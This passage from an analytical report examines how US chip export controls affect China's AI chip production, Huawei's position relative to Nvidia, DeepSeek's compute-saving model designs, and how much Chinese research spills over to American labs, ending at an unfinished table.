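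US rules keep these designers from having their chips made at TSMC, so most depend on SMIC, China's leading foundry. SMIC's best process in mass production belongs to the 7-nanometre class (a smaller number means more densely packed transistors, the switches that do the computing). It fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits 224 million. TSMC prints its finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines. Only the Dutch company ASML sells these machines, and it may not ship them to China. SMIC uses older machines and prints the same layer in several passes, which is slower and more expensive. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, July 2026) describes SMIC's 7-nanometre capacity as a more immediate limit than design skill.

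High-bandwidth memory is scarcer still. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, could supply very little of it at the start of 2026. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks abroad before the controls of December 2024, but Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026. Huawei's best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, contained memory from South Korea and processors that Huawei had obtained from TSMC through a front company.

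Chinese toolmakers such as Naura now sell furnaces and etching machines for older processes. Scientists in Shenzhen have reportedly built a prototype EUV lithography machine, partly from old ASML components, but Epoch AI doesn't expect China to produce such machines in useful numbers before 2030.

### How the Ascend 950 compares with Nvidia's chips

Huawei's flagship chip for 2026 comes in two versions with the same processor. The 950PR has memory that is slower but easier to get, and is meant for the first stage of inference, when a model reads the prompt. The 950DT, planned for the last quarter of 2026, has high-bandwidth memory for the second stage, when the model writes its answer and the chip constantly reads from memory.

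At 8-bit arithmetic, the 950 is about half as fast as Nvidia's H100 from 2022. Its distance from Nvidia's newer chips depends on the measure:

| | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia B300 | Nvidia Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit operations per second | 2 quadrillion | 13.5 quadrillion | 35 quadrillion |
| Memory bandwidth | 4 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 22 TB/s |

Nvidia's B300 is almost seven times as fast as Huawei's 950DT at arithmetic but has only twice the bandwidth. Epoch AI assumes prices of $40,000 for the B300 and $20,000 for the 950DT. At those prices, the two chips would offer equal bandwidth per dollar, but the B300 would offer 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar. Actual performance probably differs more, because Huawei's software is less mature.

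Huawei tries to compensate by connecting more chips. Its newest system links 8,192 of them, compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack. But any two chips in the Nvidia rack can communicate at full speed, while distant chips in Huawei's system share slower connections.

Forecasts show Huawei falling further behind in chip performance but not in years. Chris McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, calculates that the best American chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's best in late 2025 and will be 17 times as powerful by 2027. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to stay about four years behind Nvidia until 2030, even though Huawei recently accelerated its plans and now aims for a sevenfold improvement over two generations. The same four-year lag corresponds to a larger performance gap because Nvidia's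 chips have been improving so quickly.

### How much Huawei produces

Huawei's total output is tiny compared with American production, according to three estimates for 2026. The Institute for Progress figures come from Senate testimony by David Feith (2026), a former White House official who supports tighter controls.

| Estimate | Huawei's output in 2026 | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| McGuire, high case | 2 million chips | 4% of Nvidia's computing power |
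| Institute for Progress | 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents | 1% to 2% of US production |
| Epoch AI | 1.5 million chips, or 880,000 H100-equivalents | Just under 4% of Nvidia's 23 million |

McGuire forecast too few chips. He considered 800,000 Ascends in 2025 a very aggressive assumption, but Epoch AI now thinks Huawei made about that many. His main conclusion still held, because Nvidia's output grew too and half of Huawei's chips in 2026 are 950PRs without high-bandwidth memory.

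Huawei's output may barely grow over the next two years. Epoch AI expects that once the stockpile of foreign memory is gone, Chinese memory alone will support about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1% of what Nvidia will make that year. Smuggling and the use of slower memory could raise that total.

Satellite images can help check these production figures. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used them to study a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia for Epoch AI. They worked out how much heat the rooftop cooling units could remove from the units' number and size, and concluded that four buildings could supply 286 megawatts to AI servers. Three of the buildings were already running in November. The researchers inferred from Huawei's sales at the time each building opened that these three held about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000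 older chips.

Together these equal about 81,000 H100s, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. Horinger is one of China's largest AI data centres, but SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times as much compute, which is more than all the chips Huawei will make in 2026 combined. The images show cooling equipment rather than chips, so they are much better evidence of the site's size than of what is inside it.

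### What China had planned before 2022

Some of this production would exist without the controls, so only the rest counts as replacement. China began its largest chip programme in 2014 and 2015, aiming to make 70% of the chips it used by the end of 2025, but it reached only about 30%. CSIS estimates that $150 billion in public money has gone into the effort so far.

The national chip fund, one part of this programme, raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014 and 204 billion in 2019. Its third phase, set up in May 2024, has 344 billion yuan, or about $48 billion. If the fund had grown by 47% again, as it did between the first two phases, the third would have had about 300 billion yuan, so only an eighth of it looks like a response to the controls of 2022. This estimate is weak because it relies on just two earlier phases, and the second followed the first American restrictions on Huawei in 2019.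 Still, it seems clear that Beijing would have spent most of this money anyway.

The controls had more influence on customers. Before 2022, Chinese chipmakers preferred foreign machines, and Chinese suppliers had only 10% to 15% of their home market for chipmaking equipment despite years of subsidies. Their share rose to 35% in 2025. If it would have stayed at 15% without the controls, then the controls account for a little over half of the 2025 share. This is only a rough guide to AI chips, where a shortage of memory limits production more than a lack of willing buyers does.

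Chinese AI companies are moving more of their budgets to domestic chips. TechNode's *Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly shift AI chip budgets to domestic suppliers* (2026), citing Reuters, says Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan ($4.2 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2027 but may redirect up to half of that. Huawei would remain its main Chinese supplier. Alibaba is relying more on T-Head, and ByteDance plans to invest more in its own processors while also buying from Huawei and Cambricon.

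Huawei was already growing before this. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* (2026) compares the $12 billion forecast with $7.5 billion in 2025. But more orders don't immediately produce more chips. As long as SMIC and CXMT are working at full capacity, each Ascend that Tencent buys leaves one fewer for other Chinese companies.

### Estimating the replacement share

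These figures allow a rough calculation of *d*:

*d* = (*a* × *C*) / (*m* × *N*)

Here *C* is China's output of AI chips and *N* is Nvidia's, both in H100-equivalents. The variable *a* is the fraction of Chinese output that exists only because of the controls, and *m* is the fraction of Nvidia's output that Chinese companies would have bought without the controls.

For 2026, *N* is 23 million. If Huawei's 880,000 is 80% of Chinese output, *C* is 1.1 million. Excluding chips that use stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory, which Huawei can't count on in future, reduces *C* to about 0.6 million.

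The value of *m* is harder to determine. McGuire notes that China provided 20% to 25% of Nvidia's revenue before the controls. But Nvidia has grown so much that 20% of its data-centre sales would now be about $86 billion a year. Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, according to Kyle Chan's congressional testimony. Chan thinks Chinese labs are held back by a lack of capital as well as a lack of chips, while McGuire attributes the low spending mainly to the lack of chips. If Chan is right, or if Beijing would have limited imports anyway, *m* could be closer to 10%.

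In Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030, China would make far more memory than most analysts expect, and Huawei would produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents. Nvidia's output should reach almost 100 million in 2028, and figures for later years are assumptions.

| Case | *C* | *N* | *m* | *a* | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, low | 0.6 million | 23 million | 25% | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 2026, middle | 1.1 million | 23 million | 20% | 0.5 | 0.12 |
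| 2026, high | 1.1 million | 23 million | 10% | 1 | 0.48 |
| 2030, Huawei stays at 1% of Nvidia's output | 2.5 million | 200 million | 20% | 0.5 | 0.03 |
| 2030, strong Chinese production | 19 million | 200 million | 20% | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| 2030, strong Chinese production, Nvidia stagnates after 2028 | 22 million | 100 million | 20% | 0.5 | 0.55 |

The most plausible value today is about 0.1, within a range of 0.05 to 0.5. The range for 2030 is 0.03 to 0.55, and most of the uncertainty is about CXMT's factories. Rhodium Group's scenarios for 2030 also depend on those factories.

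China can replace a smaller share of the compute that the controls have only just blocked, and very little of it in 2027. Before the November rule, China's rented foreign compute was on course to rise from about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), which cites the South China Morning Post. The lost growth of 1.8 million is twice Huawei's output for 2026, and other customers have already ordered Huawei's chips.

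The calculation also treats the chip controls separately from the controls on machines and memory, which work in the opposite direction. A ban on Nvidia chips sends customers to Huawei, but a ban on EUV machines and foreign memory keeps Huawei from supplying those customers. Without any American controls, Huawei could order processors from TSMC and memory from Samsung, and might well make more and better chips than it does now. For the whole package of controls, *d* could therefore be zero or negative.

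Even a large change in *d* has a limited effect on the frontier. Suppose, as before, that the controls block 16 of every 100 units of compute. If the spillover share *s* is 0.3, raising *d* from 0.1 to 0.6 adds 2.4 units of research input, which brings the frontier forward by about 11 days. If *s* is 0.1, the gain is about 4 days.

### What duplication costs and what it adds

When SMIC's engineers work out how to make 7-nanometre chips, which TSMC has sold since 2018, they add almost nothing to the world's knowledge, because any number of companies can use an idea once somebody has found it. SMIC's factories do add to the world's compute, because a chip can only be in one data centre at a time.

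Some Chinese research is new because the controls rule out the usual methods. Since SMIC can't print smaller transistors, Huawei plans to stack two layers of them, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Its 2026 phone chip uses this for some circuits, and Huawei reports a 54% increase in transistor density. But the first Ascend with stacked layers should arrive in 2030, and Nvidia is expected to stack denser layers in 2028. Huawei could still speed up progress at the frontier if it solves problems such as heat or defects first and publishes the solutions.

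CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* gives more radical examples, including a Peking University transistor that reportedly runs 40% faster than TSMC's 3-nanometre devices and uses 10% less energy. Going from one good transistor to an affordable chip with billions of them usually takes many years, so such results are unlikely to affect AI this decade.

Most of the money for China's chip industry would not otherwise have gone into AI research. The national fund exists to build up the chip industry and would presumably have spent its money on chips even without the controls. Tencent's money still goes to AI but buys less computing power. Half of its Nvidia budget is $2.1 billion, which would buy about 105,000 Ascend 950DTs, with the computing power of 53,000 H100s. At Epoch AI's prices, the same sum would buy B300s with the computing power of about 130,000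 H100s.

Chinese labs also lose research time. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese lab, tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still couldn't complete a training run and went back to Nvidia. Training on Chinese chips may be getting easier. The delivery company Meituan says it has trained a model with a trillion parameters on 50,000 of them. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is plausible. If domestic chips become easier to use, these delays will mostly have been temporary.

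### Competition for chipmaking machines

China's factories could slow frontier AI more directly if they bought machines that TSMC or the South Korean memory makers needed. They can't buy EUV machines, but they buy many other tools from the same suppliers. At Besi, the Dutch market leader in machines that bond chips on top of each other, China's share of sales rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter.

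A memory-making machine also adds less to the world's compute in China than in South Korea. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips provide 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte of memory as Huawei's in 2026, and will provide nine times as much in 2028. If a machine makes the same amount of memory in either country, then at the 2028 ratio a new Chinese memory factory raises the world's total compute only when less than one ninth of its machines would otherwise have gone to Nvidia's suppliers. The frontier gains only when that fraction is below about 3%, assuming *s* is 0.3.

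Rising sales to China may not have made other buyers wait, because equipment makers can expand, and Chinese orders help pay for that. The machines also last for many years, so a Chinese order in 2024, before the worst of the shortage, probably did little harm to other buyers. Orders placed now are more likely to delay others, while SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron are all building new factories.

### Will the controls create a second full supplier?

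Critics of the controls often argue that forcing China to build a complete chip industry may, in the long run, give the United States a strong competitor and the world more AI chips than it would otherwise have had.

CSIS makes the best case that the controls have sped up Chinese self-sufficiency. For decades, Beijing pushed Chinese companies to buy domestic chips and machines, but they resisted because foreign products were better. The controls made foreign supply unreliable, so these companies now have their own reasons to buy Chinese products. Their orders give Chinese suppliers revenue and experience that subsidies alone had not provided. CSIS cites a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that Chinese companies will supply half of China's AI chip market in 2026.

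Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) adds that Huawei sells phones and network equipment in much of the world, and could use this customer base to sell complete AI systems. Brookings therefore recommends selling China good chips, though not the best ones, to weaken the incentive to invest in alternatives. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) says the size of China's protected market lets companies lower their costs and pay for research. No single Western country's market can do the same.

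McGuire counters that even if Huawei made a hundred times as many chips by 2027, it would have less than half of Nvidia's total computing power. He sees this weakness as evidence that the controls work and a reason to keep them. Feith adds that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable American controls, so selling it more chips would not make Beijing give up its plans.

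Much of this disagreement arises because the claims concern different products. CSIS has good evidence for older chips and the machines that make them, where Chinese suppliers mainly lacked customers. But Huawei already has more customers than it can serve. It lacks memory and advanced lithography, and extra demand can't quickly fix either shortage. TrendForce's forecast of a 50% share is weak evidence of Chinese strength, because the share rises when Nvidia leaves the market, even if Huawei makes no more chips.

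A second full supplier before 2030 is therefore unlikely. One becomes more plausible after that if China can make EUV machines or stack processors cheaply. China still plans a large expansion. *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026) reports that the government's target is backed by $532 billion of planned investment over five years. If the target counts 16-bit operations, as Chinese figures often do, it equals about 10 million H100s, only a fifth of what the whole world will have by the end of 2026.

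More Chinese chips also wouldn't go directly to frontier labs. Huawei could help them indirectly by competing with Nvidia in other countries and forcing it to lower prices, but it would first need enough chips to export. That delay matters because extra capacity is most valuable now. CNAS (2026), another Washington think tank, expects chip production to limit the growth of AI compute for at least the next year.

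### Chinese memory and the global shortage

Memory is the one area where Chinese factories could soon help American labs. HBM and the ordinary memory in phones and computers are both made from DRAM, the standard working memory, and manufacturers can shift some capacity between them. If CXMT sells more ordinary memory, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron can use more of their factories to make the HBM in Nvidia's chips. American labs would benefit even if they learned nothing from Chinese research.

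CXMT is now large enough for this to matter. According to CSIS, its share of the world memory market grew from almost nothing around 2020 to about 5% by early 2025. In September 2026, *China’s CXMT’s #4 HBM rank, & Apple iPhone bid* (Parekh, 2026) put its share of DRAM at 10% and reported that Xiaomi would use its memory in a flagship phone. Investors expect more competition. *The China Chip Shock* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that SK Hynix's shares fell by more than 10% on 13 October after news of CXMT's plans for server memory. Lower prices would help buyers at first, but they could persuade the established companies to build fewer factories.

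The controls didn't cause this relief and may reduce it. CXMT began as part of China's earlier chip programme, and restrictions on equipment make it harder for the company to expand. CXMT is also giving more of its production to AI chips because Huawei can no longer legally buy foreign HBM. Epoch AI expects HBM to take up about 9% of CXMT's DRAM capacity in 2026 and more than 30% by 2030. Without the controls, CXMT could use more of that capacity for phones and computers, but Huawei would then compete with Nvidia for South Korean HBM.

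## DeepSeek's models: efficiency under scarcity, and who benefits from it

Chinese labs can also respond to a shortage of chips by getting more out of each one. DeepSeek is the best-known example, partly because it publishes detailed reports on how it builds its models. American labs can read these reports, so DeepSeek's work helps determine the spillover share *s*, which measures how much Chinese compute adds to American research.

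### How DeepSeek's models save compute

DeepSeek's V2, released in May 2024, combined two designs that account for much of the company's later efficiency. One of them, called mixture of experts, reduces arithmetic. An ordinary language model uses all its parameters for every token (a word or part of a word), while a mixture-of-experts model contains many small networks, the experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. The larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) has 1.6 trillion and uses 49 billion, so the share used for each token has fallen from about 6% to 3%.

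V2 also compressed the model's attention memory. A model looks back at all the earlier tokens before it writes a new one, and it keeps a record of each, usually in HBM, to avoid reprocessing the whole text. In a long conversation, these records can take up more memory than anything else. DeepSeek has kept shrinking them by merging neighbouring records, sharing them between the model's layers and storing them as 4-bit numbers. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the company's September 2026 model needs 890 bytes per token, 437 times less than its first model. For a text of a million tokens, the records take up about 0.9 gigabytes. The first model would have needed about 390 gigabytes, nearly the full memory of five H100s.

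DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers for most of the arithmetic in training V3, instead of the 16-bit numbers that had been usual. 8-bit numbers take up half the memory, and Nvidia's chips process them about twice as fast, but their rounding errors can ruin a training run. DeepSeek limited the errors by scaling small blocks of numbers separately and keeping the most sensitive steps at higher precision.

DeepSeek then added sparse attention in 2025. For each new token, a scoring step that takes little compute picks the earlier tokens that seem most relevant, and the model compares the new token with only those instead of all of them. On a text of a million tokens, the larger V4 model does 27% as much arithmetic per token as its predecessor, V3.2, even though it is bigger than V3.2.

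DeepSeek also had to work around the slow links between H800s, the chips Nvidia made for China. The model's experts are spread over many chips, so each token's data has to travel to the right ones and back. In V3, DeepSeek limited each token to experts on at most four servers and scheduled the work so that the chips kept calculating while data was on its way. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite DeepSeek's methods for dividing work between chips as an example of countering restrictions with innovation.

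V4 drops the limit on servers and divides the experts into small groups, or waves. While a chip calculates one wave, it receives the data for the next and sends off the results of the previous one. The model runs 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast this way as it does with good software that doesn't overlap these steps. According to the V4 report, each gigabyte per second of link speed is enough for about 6.1 trillion operations per second, and faster links than that bring little benefit.

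### What V3's training budget leaves out

DeepSeek's technical report on V3 says training took 2.788 million H800-hours. The main training took 2.664 million hours, the extension to longer texts took 119,000, and the final stage, which teaches the model to follow instructions, took 5,000. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, the training cost $5.576 million. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips, so the work took about 57 days.

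The report states that this figure excludes earlier research and experiments, which is why Bank of America called it misleading, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. DeepSeek's total spending was far higher. The company reportedly had about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation in January 2025, worth around $1 billion. If so, those chips could have supplied V3's chip-hours in a little over two days.

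In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that V3's cost fit an existing trend. He guessed that the cost of training a model of given quality was falling about fourfold a year. His company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, trained some months before V3, had cost "a few $10M's", and he judged V3 to be worse by a margin equivalent to at least a twofold difference in training cost. Combining the two estimates, he thought a model of V3's quality could cost one-eighth as much as the American models of a year before without breaking the trend.

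His argument depends on the speed of the trend and the discount for quality, both of which are uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a yearly improvement of roughly two- to sixfold. The table uses an assumed gap of nine months from Sonnet's training to V3's.

| Yearly fall in cost | Expected saving after nine months | Expected saving if V3 is also worse by a factor of 2 |
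|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.7 times cheaper | 3.4 times cheaper |
| 4-fold | 2.8 times cheaper | 5.7 times cheaper |
| 6-fold | 3.8 times cheaper | 7.7 times cheaper |

If Sonnet cost between $20 million and $40 million, V3 was 3.6 to 7.2 times cheaper. Under Amodei's assumptions, which include a discount for V3's lower quality, the expected saving is 5.7-fold, so V3 was on trend. If the two models were equally good, V3 was up to 2.5 times cheaper than his trend of fourfold a year implied. Amodei runs a competitor and supports the controls, so his discount for quality deserves some suspicion, but his trend is not unusual. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists two other estimates, both equivalent to about threefold a year. V3 was therefore good engineering, perhaps up to a year ahead of the trend in cost, but its saving was far smaller than the hundredfold that a comparison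 of $6 million with "billions" suggests.

### Which savings the controls explain

Efficient methods alone are no evidence that chip scarcity caused them, because a lab with all the chips it wanted would still try to get more out of each one. They are evidence of the export controls' influence only if they solve a problem that the controls created.

| Method | What it saves | Link to the controls |
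|---|---|---|
| Limit on servers per token (V3) | Traffic between chips | Strong, because the H800 had slower links |
| Overlap of calculation and data transfer (V3, V4) | Waiting time for data | Partial, because it also speeds up unrestricted chips |
| Software for Huawei's Ascend chips (2026) | Dependence on Nvidia | Strong |
| Mixture of experts (V2 onwards) | Arithmetic | Weak |
| Compressed attention memory (V2 onwards) | HBM | Weak, although HBM is scarcer in China |
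| 8-bit and 4-bit numbers (V3 onwards) | Arithmetic and memory | Weak |
| Sparse attention (V3.2 onwards) | Arithmetic on long texts | Weak |

Most of the largest savings are in the rows with a weak link. Google researchers had published large mixture-of-experts models before 2022, and every company that sells access to a model wants to serve more customers per chip. DeepSeek used its latest savings to do this. When it introduced V4.1-Flash, it lowered its prices and moved customers of the larger V4-Pro to the new, smaller model (DeepSeek, 2026).

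DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but bans on advanced chips were. Amodei disagreed. He guessed that the leading American labs had only two to three times as many chips as DeepSeek, and wrote that the controls were not the main reason DeepSeek innovated.

Liang's claim has become more convincing since then. Amodei himself expected the controls to widen the chip gap greatly with the next generation of data centres. In October 2026, *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) said that DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs". But Liang's claim is about what limited the company's growth, and it would be true even if DeepSeek would have developed the same methods with unlimited chips.

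### Does scarcity cause more innovation?

According to the induced-innovation hypothesis, companies direct more of their research at saving an input when it becomes scarce or expensive. If this holds for the export controls, Chinese labs do more research on saving compute than they would with unrestricted access to Nvidia's chips, even though they may make fewer discoveries overall. The controls help the frontier in this way only if the extra efficiency research is more useful to American labs than the research Chinese labs gave up for lack of chips.

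Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test for AI in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*. They searched the titles and abstracts of AI papers for terms related to saving compute, such as "quantization" and "KV cache", and counted the contributions of authors at Chinese and American institutions each quarter. After the October 2022 controls, the Chinese count rose relative to the American one in several areas, including compression and efficient inference.

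This fits the hypothesis, but the general growth of Chinese research could produce the same result. Suppose China and the United States each publish 1,000 AI papers a quarter, 100 of them on efficiency. If China's total grows to 2,000 and America's to 1,200, and efficiency remains 10% of each, China will publish 80 more efficiency papers than the United States. Comparing the share of each country's papers that are on efficiency would avoid this problem. The data also begin only in 2022, so they show little of the trends before the controls. ChatGPT appeared a few weeks after the controls, which makes the effects of the two hard to separate.

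Jin and colleagues also found that developers in China copied open-source language-model software more often in the weeks around four US policy events. Weekly copies per project rose by 0.143 in the Chinese group and 0.012 in the American group. However, the researchers assigned developers to countries by the time of day, and one of the four events was the CHIPS Act, a subsidy law.

Studies of earlier restrictions have better comparison groups but disagree:

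| Study | Restriction | Effect on Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|
| Liu, Liu and colleagues, in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* | 2007 rule on goods with military uses | Research spending up 49%, patents up 41% |
| Cao, De Nicola and colleagues, in *Technological Decoupling?* | US sanctions on Chinese companies | Fewer and worse patents |
| *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* | Entity List, 2017 to 2022 | More patents and research spending |
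| Yu, Wang and Zhang, in *Research on the Influence of Export Control on Chinese Enterprise Innovation* | Entity List, 2010 to 2017 | Less innovation at first, more internal research later |
| *The Impact of the Trade War* (2024) | Sanctions during the trade war | No significant effect |

Liu and colleagues have the most convincing design because they compare restricted goods with goods that the government considered restricting but did not. Patents in technologies related to the restricted goods rose by 65%, which suggests that companies tried to make what they could no longer import. That effort resembles Huawei's chip programme more than DeepSeek's work on algorithms.

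Cao and colleagues found that sanctioned companies patented less mainly because they worked less with American inventors, and that companies that already had many patents suffered less, which helps to explain the negative results. DeepSeek probably depends on such partnerships less than most companies, since it can learn from published work. Sanctions can also limit how companies respond by leaving them less money for research. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) found that being put on the Entity List reduced companies' revenue, employment and assets.

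The evidence makes it plausible that chip scarcity redirected Chinese research, but it does not show that Chinese labs have produced more useful AI research in total than they would have with more chips.

### How many chips it takes to invent a method

Chinese labs can only invent better methods if they have enough compute to test them. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, July 2025) estimates how much compute this testing takes. Barnett listed 36 innovations that Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3 used in pre-training, the main stage of training. He then added up the compute for the experiments in the paper that introduced each one.

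Half of the innovations would have been possible with no more than eight H100s. The Transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, needed only eight much older Nvidia chips. A quarter required almost no arithmetic because they reorganise a calculation without changing its result. Testing them may still take many chips for a short time.

The compute needed for the experiments behind an innovation grew 2.53-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38), excluding innovations that needed a negligible amount. If the trends continue to 2028, a typical innovation will need about 1,000 H100s and 10^24 operations, which would take those chips about a month at 40% of their top speed. The chips DeepSeek reportedly had in early 2025 could complete around 600 such projects a year if they were used for nothing else.

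Barnett concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries. His numbers support the weaker claim that the controls do not prevent Chinese labs from making discoveries. He counts only experiments that appear in the published papers, but a lab may try many ideas before one works. He also leaves out closed labs' innovations, later tests at larger scale, the earlier research behind each method, and everything after pre-training, such as the reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models. A lab with fewer chips can still run any one of these experiments, but not as many of them.

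*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how well additional researchers can make up for missing chips, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek up to 2024. It measures this by the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 if researchers and compute can easily replace each other and close to 0 if a lab needs both in fixed proportions.

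Whitfill and Wu's basic model gives 2.58, which would mean that a lab could compensate for a shortage of chips by hiring researchers. Their second model assumes that experiments have to grow along with the largest models, and gives about 0, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra compute. The data are not enough to determine which model is right, because there are only 27 observations, one per company and year, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute.

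An informal guess lies between these extremes. A commenter on *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* expects a lab with a fifth of the compute and the same researchers to make algorithmic progress about half as fast. That implies an exponent of ln 2 / ln 5 ≈ 0.43, so halving Chinese compute would leave 0.5^0.43, or 74%, of the original pace. If AI systems did all the research, they would need chips too, and the commenter would expect progress to be 3.5 times slower with a fifth of the compute. Halving compute would then leave 58% of the original pace.

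### Methods that pay off only at scale

A method that takes few resources to discover can still be worth most to the lab with the largest training runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated the sources of efficiency gains in language models. An earlier study had estimated that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed individual improvements, such as better optimisers and activation functions, from a small model and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same accuracy. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten.

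They then compared the Transformer with the LSTM, the older design it replaced, at several sizes. To reach an easy target, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute. For a harder one it needed 29 times as much. The advantage of the Transformer therefore grows with the size of the training run. Extended to the training runs of 2023, their results give the following breakdown:

| Source of the gain | Factor |
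|---|---|
| Switch from the LSTM to the early Transformer | 352 |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7 |
| Improvements that help equally at every scale | 2.6 |
| Total | about 3,360 |

The two gains that depend on scale make up 88% of the total efficiency gain, measured logarithmically. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the total gain is less than 100-fold at small scale.

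These results rest on a long extrapolation, because the largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters. They also stop in 2023, so they do not cover most of DeepSeek's work. Mixture of experts appears only as a constant factor of 2, taken from other studies. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* adds that estimates of software progress could be wrong by almost a factor of ten, and that better data may explain most of that progress.

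Barnett and Gundlach's group agree more than their conclusions suggest. Google needed only eight chips to develop the Transformer, but the design saved the most for companies that could train on thousands. This example counts somewhat against Josephson's argument in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the improvements that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and validate. The argument is more convincing about validation, because someone who tested the Transformer only on tiny models would have underestimated it. A lab that lacks the compute for large tests may overlook the next improvement of this kind.

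Scarcity might also change what researchers look for. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that past innovations may have favoured large training runs because compute was growing so fast. If their compute stays limited, Chinese researchers might concentrate on methods that suit small runs. This would support the induced-innovation hypothesis, but it would also make their discoveries less useful to American labs.

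### What American labs take from Chinese research

Labs that publish their methods credit Chinese work. DeepSeek invented a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, which has a model write several answers to the same question and rewards those that score above the group's average. GRPO therefore doesn't need a second large network to evaluate the answers. Nvidia used GRPO for its Llama-Nemotron models in 2025 and also trained them on answers from DeepSeek's R1. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit lab in Seattle, built on GRPO for its Olmo 3 models. AMD's *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) cites the DeepSeek reports on V2, V3 and V4, though a citation is weaker evidence than a stated use.

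None of these developers has the world's best models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google rarely disclose how their leading models work, so outsiders cannot tell what they have adopted. Amodei praised V3's handling of attention memory and its use of mixture of experts as genuine innovations. He expected American labs to apply any of DeepSeek's methods they hadn't already discovered, but also wrote that they would reach the same costs without copying. These labs have several times as many chips, so they may well have found some of the methods earlier without disclosing them.

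Jin and colleagues found that researchers at American companies often mention Chinese models in their papers, while American patents hardly ever do. They suspect that legal and political caution keeps the models out of patents. A mention in a paper may also mean only that the researchers used a Chinese model as a benchmark. Cao and colleagues provide firmer evidence that knowledge flows in both directions. They found that after sanctions in a field of technology, American companies with Chinese partners also produced fewer patents.

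Chinese labs use foreign ideas at least as much. Only five of the 17 innovations that Barnett lists for DeepSeek-V3 came from DeepSeek itself, and he thinks even that is too high because companies tend to cite their own work. V4.1-Flash takes its basic structure from YOCO, a 2024 design by researchers at Microsoft and Tsinghua University. American labs can therefore get some improvements from Chinese papers that refine methods first published in the West.

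DeepSeek still publishes a great deal. It released the parameters of V4.1-Flash under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, along with a detailed report. In December 2026 it also released the software it uses to run the model for customers on Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Jin and colleagues say Moonshot and Z.ai have become more open over time. Alibaba has released more than 100 versions of its Qwen2.5 model but kept Qwen3-Max, the largest model of the next generation, closed.

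The labs' publications may nevertheless become less useful to American readers. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to work mainly with Huawei's chips by 2028 or even 2027, and software written for these chips doesn't help a lab that uses Nvidia's. Also, according to the V4.1-Flash report, the later stages of training involved no new algorithms, and the changes were in the data. Readers can copy an algorithm from a paper more easily than a large set of training tasks.

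### Estimating the spillover share

There is no direct measurement of *s*, but it can be divided into parts that are easier to judge:

*s* = *p* × *n* × *u*

Here *p* is the fraction of useful Chinese results that the labs publish in time to matter, and *n* is the fraction of those that American labs had not found and would not soon have found themselves. The last factor, *u*, is the value of such a result to an American lab compared with a result from its own research. This value is below 1 when a method suits smaller training runs or different chips. The values are rough judgements.

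| Case | *p* | *n* | *u* | *s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
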